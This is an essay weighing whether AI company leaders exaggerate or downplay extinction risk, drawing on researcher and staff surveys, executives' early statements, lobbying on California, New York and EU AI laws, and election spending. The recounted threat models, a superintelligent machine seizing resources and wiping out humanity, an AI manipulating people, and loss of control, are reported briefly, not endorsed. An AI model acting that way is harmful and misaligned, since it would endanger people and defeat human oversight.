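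Some sceptics may have chosen not to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, declined, and in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* he objected that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. Grace cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents had such reasons, though she thinks that share is unlikely and its effect would be small. A tenth would be about 1,700 people, compared with the 2,778 who took part. If all 1,700 had answered close to zero, the median could have been lower than 5 percent. Grace has better evidence that people with a strong interest in the subject did not produce the result, since respondents who had given it little or no thought also had a median of 5 percent.

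The level of concern also predates the companies' publicity. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. The median was the same in 2023, after the heads of three frontier companies had signed the Statement on AI Risk. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Those experts saw about a one in three chance that superhuman AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Some of them were attending conferences on human-level AI, so they were not a representative sample of the field.

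### A survey that did not mention extinction

When a question doesn't mention existential risk, few AI researchers name it as their main worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, 77 percent of them at universities or research organisations. The survey, held in the summer of 2024, included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk and another 4 percent named alignment and control, while 5 percent named hype. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs.

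The two teams have criticised each other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Grace says the response rate to O'Donovan's survey was 4 percent, while O'Donovan's team reports 7.6 percent. Both figures are correct, because 7.6 percent of the 99,516 people emailed started the survey, but only 4.3 percent were included in the analysis.

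The results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will someday cause extinction and still worry more about what criminals will do with it this year. A question that allows only one answer doesn't record anyone's second-ranked worry. But academics have different priorities from the executives who talk about extinction, and this fits the distraction claim. It also weakens Alexander's statement, based only on probabilities, that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those at companies.

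Opinion has probably moved since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Fudenberg and Koh mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. However, only people who agree with a letter sign it, and by then researchers had read the companies' own warnings.

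Polls of the public have the same problem. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The poll cannot show what Americans would have thought if nobody in the industry had spoken.

### What company staff expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and the public mostly the same questions. It surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff but only 39 percent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then.

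These findings concern capabilities and jobs, not extinction. They are still relevant because hype about AI and fear of it both start from the belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful, and Anthropic's staff hold that belief far more strongly than the public does. In both groups, however, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

Staff may expect more because they use better tools, because optimists apply for jobs at Anthropic, or because they own shares. The survey cannot separate these explanations. When its designers ran the answers through Anthropic's economic model, the median employee's answers implied US growth of 17.1 percent in 2030, compared with 5.4 percent for the median member of the public. Anthropic published the results five weeks before its shares began trading, and investors would have liked the higher figure.

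Field and colleagues found a similar divide. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Most of the interviewees with little concern about such automation were academics. Yet 20 of the 25 interviewees ranked it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. These proportions can't be generalised to the whole field, because 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part and ten of the 25 who did came through personal contacts and recommendations. Like proponents of the hype claim, the more sceptical interviewees explained the divide by saying that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

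### Leaders before they had companies to sell

Shane Legg had no company when he finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. He ended it by discussing how powerful a superintelligent machine would be and the need to prepare to avoid disaster. In 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, he said on the forum LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Demis Hassabis left less early evidence of his views. He and his co-founders asked for an ethics board when they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, which suggests concern, though the board would also have given them some say over their new owner.

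In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman explained how AI might cause extinction. A machine that "doesn't care about us much either way" could pursue some other goal, take the resources people need and wipe out humanity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage. Nick Bostrom had made the same argument the year before in *Superintelligence*.

Dario Amodei's record is the hardest to explain by financial motives. On 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford, he took part in a strategy discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded to study the dangers of advanced AI. The transcript runs to 62 pages. About a year later, he took his first job in the AI industry, at the Chinese company Baidu. The discussion does not show that he already held his present view of the odds,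 but it shows that the subject interested him before he worked in the industry.

Alexander also quotes a podcast from July 2017, when Amodei was leading a safety team of two at OpenAI. Amodei feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that might eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley says Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

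Amodei's 2026 call for the whole industry to slow down therefore resembles something he wanted nine years earlier, as an employee. But in 2021 he helped found another competitor in the race he had wanted to prevent, which is harder to reconcile with that call.

### Whether their tone followed their interests

A person can hold a belief for years but decide whether to voice it based on the audience. Altman's emphasis has changed repeatedly. He wrote about extinction in 2015, left it out of his testimony to Congress in May 2023 and signed the Statement on AI Risk two weeks later. His optimistic essay on the "intelligence age" appeared on 23 September 2024, nine days before OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), in September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level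 access to OpenAI.

If fear attracted investors, the September 2024 essay would have been a good place to include it. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the next month, also focused on benefits, describing cured diseases and rapid economic growth, though it said that most people underestimated both the benefits and the risks of AI. Six weeks later, Amazon announced that it would invest another $4 billion in Anthropic. Two essays are a small sample, and companies that raise money this often are nearly always close to a funding round. Still, both men wrote optimistically when they needed investors, which fits the claim that companies downplay the risks better than the claim that they exaggerate them.

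The autumn of 2026 fits less well, since Amodei's warnings grew louder as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. But he had already supported a slower pace in January. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that he and Hassabis both said at the World Economic Forum that they favoured one but doubted an international agreement was feasible. Hassabis has changed his tone least. In September he said that Amodei's direction was right but the details still needed work. Google's other businesses would have shielded him from investor pressure in any case.

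Some company scientists were blunter than their employers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Calling a model dangerously powerful might impress customers, but it is harder to see how a company would gain sales by admitting that it has no plan to control the model's successors.

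### People who left

Former employees have inside knowledge and no longer need to please an employer. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, after ten years there. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and added that the company had acted responsibly. Giving up his salary was a modest sacrifice, since most people have retired by that age. His warnings also made it harder for him to take simple satisfaction in his legacy, because he did much to invent the methods behind modern AI.

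Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. He did not lose the money, because OpenAI abandoned the threat after the terms became public, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused. Few people would have taken that risk if they thought the danger was imaginary.

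Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic that might have been worth millions, by Alexander's estimate. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This is the most direct insider testimony for the claim that people at AI companies downplay their fears in public, though it is one man's account of conversations that nobody else can check.

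Paul Christiano, the other member of Amodei's two-person safety team in 2017, left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

People who leave AI companies are not a representative sample of insiders. Alexander counts dozens who left to raise the alarm, but more than a thousand people still at Anthropic answered its survey in August. People who leave because they find warnings of doom silly rarely say so publicly, and newspapers would be less interested if they did. Some who left have also gained a new stake in the question. Kokotajlo and Christiano both went on to found organisations whose work matters more if the danger is real.

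The companies may change as people who believe the warnings leave. In November, Nolan described Anthropic as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it, and its staff as a mix of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, and people who hoped to profit from the listing. Amodei's sincerity in 2013 is weak evidence of what colleagues who arrived in 2026 will want.

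Most of the estimates below come from a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Kokotajlo's is from Alexander.

| Person | Chance of catastrophe | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Campaigner and author |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 80% | Left OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Left OpenAI |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | Professor |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% | Runs an AI company |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Runs Anthropic |
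| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Left Google |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | Runs an AI company |

Amodei's range is close to those of Hinton and Bengio and well below those of the two men who left OpenAI. If company heads exaggerated for profit, their estimates should be nearer the top. But these people are famous partly for their opinions, and they do not all mean the same thing by catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei on the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that humanity survives. Hinton's figure also varies, and Alexander quotes him as saying between 10 and 50 percent.

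### Executives who see little danger

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He became head of AI research at Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 and currently runs a company worth about $3 billion. He has told the public for years that fear of extinction is misplaced.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, including LeCun's. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with people developing countermeasures along the way. He argues that if a hostile AI tried to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant would block it, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

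Koçak and colleagues compared him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The two agree about what AI can do today and how bad extinction would be. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Both could hold these views honestly, although Koçak and colleagues make no claim about anyone's motives.

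LeCun also has a stake. He argues that language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence, and his company is developing an alternative. If he is right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are both less dangerous and less valuable than the companies say. He used to work at Meta, which gave away the weights of its models, a practice that strict safety rules could have ended. None of this shows that he is wrong or insincere. But Alexander mentions LeCun's $3 billion company right before noting that LeCun isn't worried, which invites readers to infer that his financial interests explain his beliefs. Alexander rejects that inference when critics make it about Amodei.

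### Where the idea came from and why companies repeat it

Katja Grace defends the companies on a narrower point in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* (2026). She recalls staying in 2009 with people in the southern San Francisco Bay Area who worried about AI, when the local group numbered about twenty. In 2013, at a retreat in Britain, she watched a debate on whether global poverty, animal welfare or extinction risk mattered most, and saw the audience shift toward extinction risk. Of the three companies, only DeepMind existed by then. Grace took part in these events and is committed to the cause, but the dates are easy to check, and they rule out the claim that AI CEOs invented the risk to hype their companies.

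Alexander goes much further. He calls the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false" because unaffiliated experts are equally concerned, the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The first two reasons are good evidence that the fear is independent of the companies and that some of their leaders sincerely hold it. They would refute the claim that executives made it up.

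Few of the more careful critics think that. Serazio's version of the hype claim accuses nobody of lying, so neither Hinton's resignation nor a transcript from 2013 counts against it. They don't count against the capture claim either, since a company could seek favourable rules by repeating a warning that others first gave in good faith. Alexander also weakens his case by describing Hinton and Bengio as unaffiliated with any major AI company just after noting that Hinton had quit Google.

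One reader of Grace's post wrote that the idea was "obviously not" invented for hype, but when considering whether it is being used for hype, wrote "I can't immediately say no!" Another reader argued that if talk of extinction only hurt the industry, most chief executives would avoid it, yet the leaders of the three big laboratories all engage with it. That is a fair point, but the same reader also noted that people who expect AI to transform the world are the most likely both to start a company that builds it and to fear the result. This would largely explain why the leaders share that fear, even if it had never made them any money.

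## What companies ask of lawmakers

Calling for regulation in general commits a company to little, but once a bill exists, the company has to support the text, oppose it or ask for changes. Those choices are the best test between the capture claim, that the company wants strict rules that hurt smaller rivals, and the downplaying claim, that it resists binding rules on itself.

### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

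On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) more cautiously suggested that the government "should consider" licensing or registration for models above a threshold of capabilities, and called for internal and external testing before release. He also told the senators that he did not want new laws to slow small companies or open-source developers.

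A threshold like this exempts a small firm only until it becomes good enough to compete. The firm would then need the agency's permission, while the companies already above the threshold would have lawyers, safety teams and a working relationship with the regulator. The proposal therefore fits the capture claim, whatever Altman intended.

In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI had lobbied for weaker regulation, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, using documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the planned AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk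 in itself. OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of large models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI may not have been solely responsible, because Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on businesses that apply AI to risky tasks rather than on the companies that build general models. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had changed a lot since then.

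OpenAI's differing positions are better explained by the dangers each set of rules covered than by a change of mind. Europe's high-risk category dealt largely with AI in areas such as hiring and education, while the licence Altman proposed was for very powerful future models. OpenAI could have changed its mind after writing its paper, which came two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony. But in May 2023, the month of the testimony, Altman also said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the remark. Welcoming the licence while resisting the European rules fits the distraction claim.

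Altman later turned against licensing. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI faced cheap competition from DeepSeek R1, so a licence that kept out newcomers would have been worth more to it than in 2023. If OpenAI had been using fear to keep out rivals, it would have had strong reason to keep asking for a licence.

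### The quarrel over open models

Many opponents of licensing worried most about its effect on open models. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and invests in AI startups, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open source. He said they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and that lobbyists used this fear to argue for damaging laws. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture AI regulation. He predicted that if they succeeded, a few companies would control the technology.

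Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture, and said governments should start discussing superhuman AI well before it arrived. He also listed more immediate dangers, including deepfakes, bias and misuse by criminals. This answered the charge about his motives but not the one about the effects of regulation, since a rule could severely harm open models even if everyone who asked for it was sincere.

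Meta's free models gave LeCun an interest of his own. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser. Their examples include remarks by LeCun and Marc Andreessen.

The best evidence that Google had a motive to suppress open models is "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", a memo by one of its engineers that leaked in May 2023. The engineer warned that outsiders were doing with $100 and small models what Google struggled to do with $10 million and large ones, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were nearly as good. A company that believed this would have reason to want a law against open models. But the engineer recommended that Google work with open-source developers and release more of its own models. Hassabis later said the memo was genuine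 but that he disagreed with its conclusions.

Google's lobbying and products don't fit the motive very well either. In 2021 it asked the EU to keep open-source software outside the AI Act (Yew and Judge, *Anti-Regulatory AI*, 2025), and the final Act includes a partial exemption. Google has released open-weight models under the name Gemma since February 2024, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Anthropic has not released the weights of its main models, so the motive is more plausible in its case. Anthropic says it keeps them closed for safety, but doing so also protects its income.

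### California's SB 1047

In 2024, all four large companies had a specific California bill to support or oppose, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, as well as versions of those models that someone had spent more than $10 million adapting. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, protect whistleblowers and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill addressed catastrophic harms, such as weapons capable of mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage.

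A startup spending $5 million on a model would have had no obligations under the bill, so the bill was poorly suited to raising small rivals' costs. It was a good test of whether large companies would accept binding rules on themselves, and most would not. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate these risks instead. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticizes large parts of the industry for fighting even this narrow measure "with all their might".

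SB 1047 could still have hurt small firms indirectly. Many of them build on models that larger companies release for free, and Meta argued that developers would stop releasing their models if the law held them responsible for how other people used those models. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout the bill. The liability argument gave Ng and LeCun a reason to oppose the bill, which put them on the same side as OpenAI and Google less than a year after the two men had accused such companies of using fear to win regulation.

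Anthropic took a middle position. In July it offered to support the bill if lawmakers dropped a proposed state agency and limited what the state could enforce before a catastrophe happened. On 15 August Wiener removed the agency and the penalty of perjury, among other changes. Six days later, Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by their size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

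Yew and Judge argue that AI companies present testing as rigorous enough for self-regulation but too immature for law, and that this steers lawmakers toward voluntary standards. They are suspicious of Anthropic's argument, in which Amodei called the young science of testing AI "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI also called the science "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. Yet the companies' own safety frameworks depend on the same tests, because the companies promise to take precautions once a model reaches some measured level of danger.

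The tension Yew and Judge identify is real, but a company isn't necessarily hypocritical if it trusts a test in its own policy and distrusts it in a statute. The company can revise a bad test next month, while a legislature may take years. Anthropic also came close to endorsing the final bill, which a company trying only to prevent regulation would not have done. Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques are useless or that companies adopted them in bad faith. Their argument suggests a way for safety work to weaken oversight. It supports the downplaying claim more than the capture claim, because the result is fewer binding rules.

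Most supporters of SB 1047 had no frontier company to protect. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Elon Musk was the main exception, since the bill would have covered models from his company xAI. Outsiders asked for stricter rules than most of the companies wanted, as the downplaying claim predicts.

### Lighter laws in California and New York

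Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which kept the computing threshold but dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and noted that the law would turn practices Anthropic already followed into requirements. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August it had written to Newsom asking that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements. Trade groups whose members include Google and Meta opposed the bill. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it a positive step.

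One former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues in early 2024 that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits this description, but the law gave it little advantage. Its largest rivals had already published frameworks of their own, and startups below the law's revenue threshold have only light duties. The maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it reported for the third quarter of 2026. Two weeks after the bill was signed, David Sacks accused Anthropic of hurting startups, but SB 53 is weak evidence for that charge.

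New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the company had not taken a position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and could harm smaller companies. The AI Alliance campaigned against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed law but continued to ask for a national standard. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

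OpenAI's support for the RAISE Act shows that it will accept some binding rules, which contradicts the simplest version of the downplaying claim. But OpenAI voiced that support only after the bill's fines had been reduced and its ban on risky releases removed.

### National rules

Most large companies have asked for federal rules in place of state ones. The result could be a strong national law or almost no law, depending on what Congress passes. In the summer of 2025, lawmakers considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal safety law to replace the state rules. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were pressing for the ban. Amodei opposed it in The New York Times as "far too blunt an instrument", and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. The ban would have helped Anthropic as much as its competitors, so his opposition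 is some of the better evidence that the company does not simply resist regulation.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable when their models harm others without being instructed to, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

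Schiff's approval rule resembles the licence that Altman recommended in 2023 and rejected in 2025. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators and speed limits resemble Amodei's recent proposals, and Altman has also backed a slowdown. Both men are now asking for much more than SB 1047 would have required. They are doing so after the government showed in June that it would use such power, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models under export controls.

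These ideas also fit the capture claim better than any of the state laws do. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the strongest models available, and a limit on the speed of progress could keep competitors from overtaking them. But it would also make Anthropic's computing commitments harder to meet. Lawmakers could reduce the companies' advantage by limiting only the leaders, so that followers could catch up. The companies' response to such a rule would be a much better test of their motives than their support for slowing down in general.

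| Law or proposal | Public statement | Lobbying position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | OpenAI called for global rules on AI | OpenAI asked that general models not count as high-risk by default | Parliament's 2023 text largely met the request |
| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI had called regulation "essential" | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Weakened, then vetoed |
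| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI both preferred national rules | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked for other regimes to count; trade groups including Google and Meta opposed it | In force since January 2026 |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Amodei called it too blunt | Google and Meta reportedly lobbied for it; Anthropic opposed it | Senate rejected it 99–1 |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Anthropic had called the earlier version too broad; the AI Alliance, which includes Meta, opposed it | Signed with smaller fines; takes effect in January 2027 |
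| Federal proposals, late 2026 | Amodei and Altman want the industry to slow down | Amodei has proposed evaluators inside companies and limits on speed | None is law |

### Money in elections

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, has received more than $140 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Super PACs are American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The network launched in August 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. In 2026, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

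Brockman donates as an individual and describes his political spending as serving OpenAI's mission. But Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, took part in the talks before the launch and advised Brockman on his donations, so it is hard to treat the network as unconnected to the company.

By 26 October 2026 the network had spent $27.4 million on primaries and $7.4 million on the general election, backing both Democrats and Republicans. Nearly a quarter of that total, $8.2 million, went to opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The next largest amount it spent on one candidate was $1.4 million in support of Jesse Jackson Jr. The network's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because many of the candidates it backed were sitting members of Congress who were likely to win anyway. The spending against Bores would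 have shown other politicians that sponsoring safety bills can draw well-funded opposition, even if it lost him no votes.

Meta has set up its own groups for state elections, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on them. Anthropic backed the other side that month, giving $20 million to Public First Action, part of a network that two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded to counter Leading the Future. Public First supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's gift was large for a single company, but only about a seventh of what Leading the Future has raised.

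Critics can call Anthropic's gift an investment in favourable rules, and political donations are rarely free of self-interest. But OpenAI's president and Meta are funding opposition to strict safety laws, which would be surprising if those laws mainly protected the largest companies. Andreessen Horowitz's position fits the capture claim better, because the firm invests in many startups that would suffer if rules favoured incumbents.

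The network's publicity has also mocked people who warn of extinction. In June 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, linked several fake accounts to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm. One, "JonathanDoomer", posed as an AI critic while posting pro-China opinions and jokes about violence against AI developers. Build American AI said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. If fear of extinction benefited the whole industry, a group with this much industry funding would have no reason to make people who warn of it look ridiculous.

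### How influence works

Public positions on bills are only part of a company's influence. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts about which kinds of industry influence mattered most. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
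|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as deciding which risks get discussed | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or steering academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The social or technical status of executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers were not yet profitable enough to seek protection from competitors, though this reason has weakened as sales have grown. Another thought that talk of regulatory barriers made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, because that cost alone keeps most firms out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025)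 observes that technology firms have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that would shield them from competition, though large ones have often exploited existing rules.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture more broadly than Sacks does. They include any policy against the public interest that results from industry influence, so a company that blocks a useful safety law has captured policy just as much as one that writes a law to ruin its rivals. Under this definition, much of the evidence for the downplaying claim is also evidence of capture. Most of their interviewees did not think US policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against assuming that it is while the debate continues. Their seventeen interviews can show how influence might work but not how often it succeeds.

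*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is less cautious and describes the companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law. The researchers looked for known methods of corporate influence in news articles about large international AI events and found 27, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Their approach captures the influence that journalists report, which may differ a good deal from what happens in private meetings.

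Another fear is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. They counted the sources cited in each comment, adjusting for length. Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

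This is evidence against the idea that companies win by submitting more research than anyone else, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues also point out that thin sourcing conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the detailed arguments to the groups that represent them. The businesses in the study came from many industries, and few of them train frontier models. Companies that can speak directly to senior officials also have less need to persuade through public comments.

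If companies exaggerate their fears to influence lawmakers, they should sound more worried in public documents than when they answer a plain question. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) compared written submissions with survey answers from 348 participants in the European Commission's consultations on AI in 2020 and 2021. Each participant had submitted a free text and rated, from 0 to 5, its concern about safety, its concern about rights, and the importance of explainable AI. A language model rated the texts on the same three subjects. The researchers put both sets of ratings on a common scale and subtracted the survey score from the text score. A positive result means a participant sounded more concerned in its text than in its survey answers, relative to the other participants.

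Business associations had the highest average, at +1.00, while public authorities averaged −0.70. Academics, campaign groups and trade unions all averaged slightly below zero or not clearly different from it. One would expect this pattern if industry groups played up their concern to regulators.

But there were only 38 business associations, and they may have written longer or more formal documents that covered every subject the Commission had raised. The model's safety ratings had almost no correlation with the participants' own (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement), probably because the model rated discussion of a risk, while the survey asked how worried the participant was. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina therefore decline to infer strategic intent. The consultations also predate ChatGPT and did not measure concern about extinction, so the result is weak evidence of why Altman or Amodei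 warn of it.

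## What companies do when caution costs them money

Holding back a finished model loses a company sales and may send customers to a rival, so it can reveal more about what the company's leaders believe than a comment to a regulator, which costs almost nothing whatever its tone. How much it reveals depends on what the company gave up, what it got in return, and whether outsiders could check its account of the decision.

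### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but released only a small version. It said it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

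OpenAI gave up very little by waiting, because it had no product to sell. It gained far more press coverage than a language model normally got in 2019. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused it of hyping its work and spreading fear. A month after the announcement, OpenAI created the subsidiary that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. The timing fits the accusation of hype, although the founders had been arguing about a for-profit version since 2017.

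Outsiders could check OpenAI's fear about GPT-2 unusually well, because in August two graduate students at Brown University rebuilt the full-sized model with about $50,000 worth of computing and published it. No flood of machine-written propaganda followed that year, so the fear was at least premature. OpenAI was worried about misuse and did not suggest that GPT-2 could escape anyone's control.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

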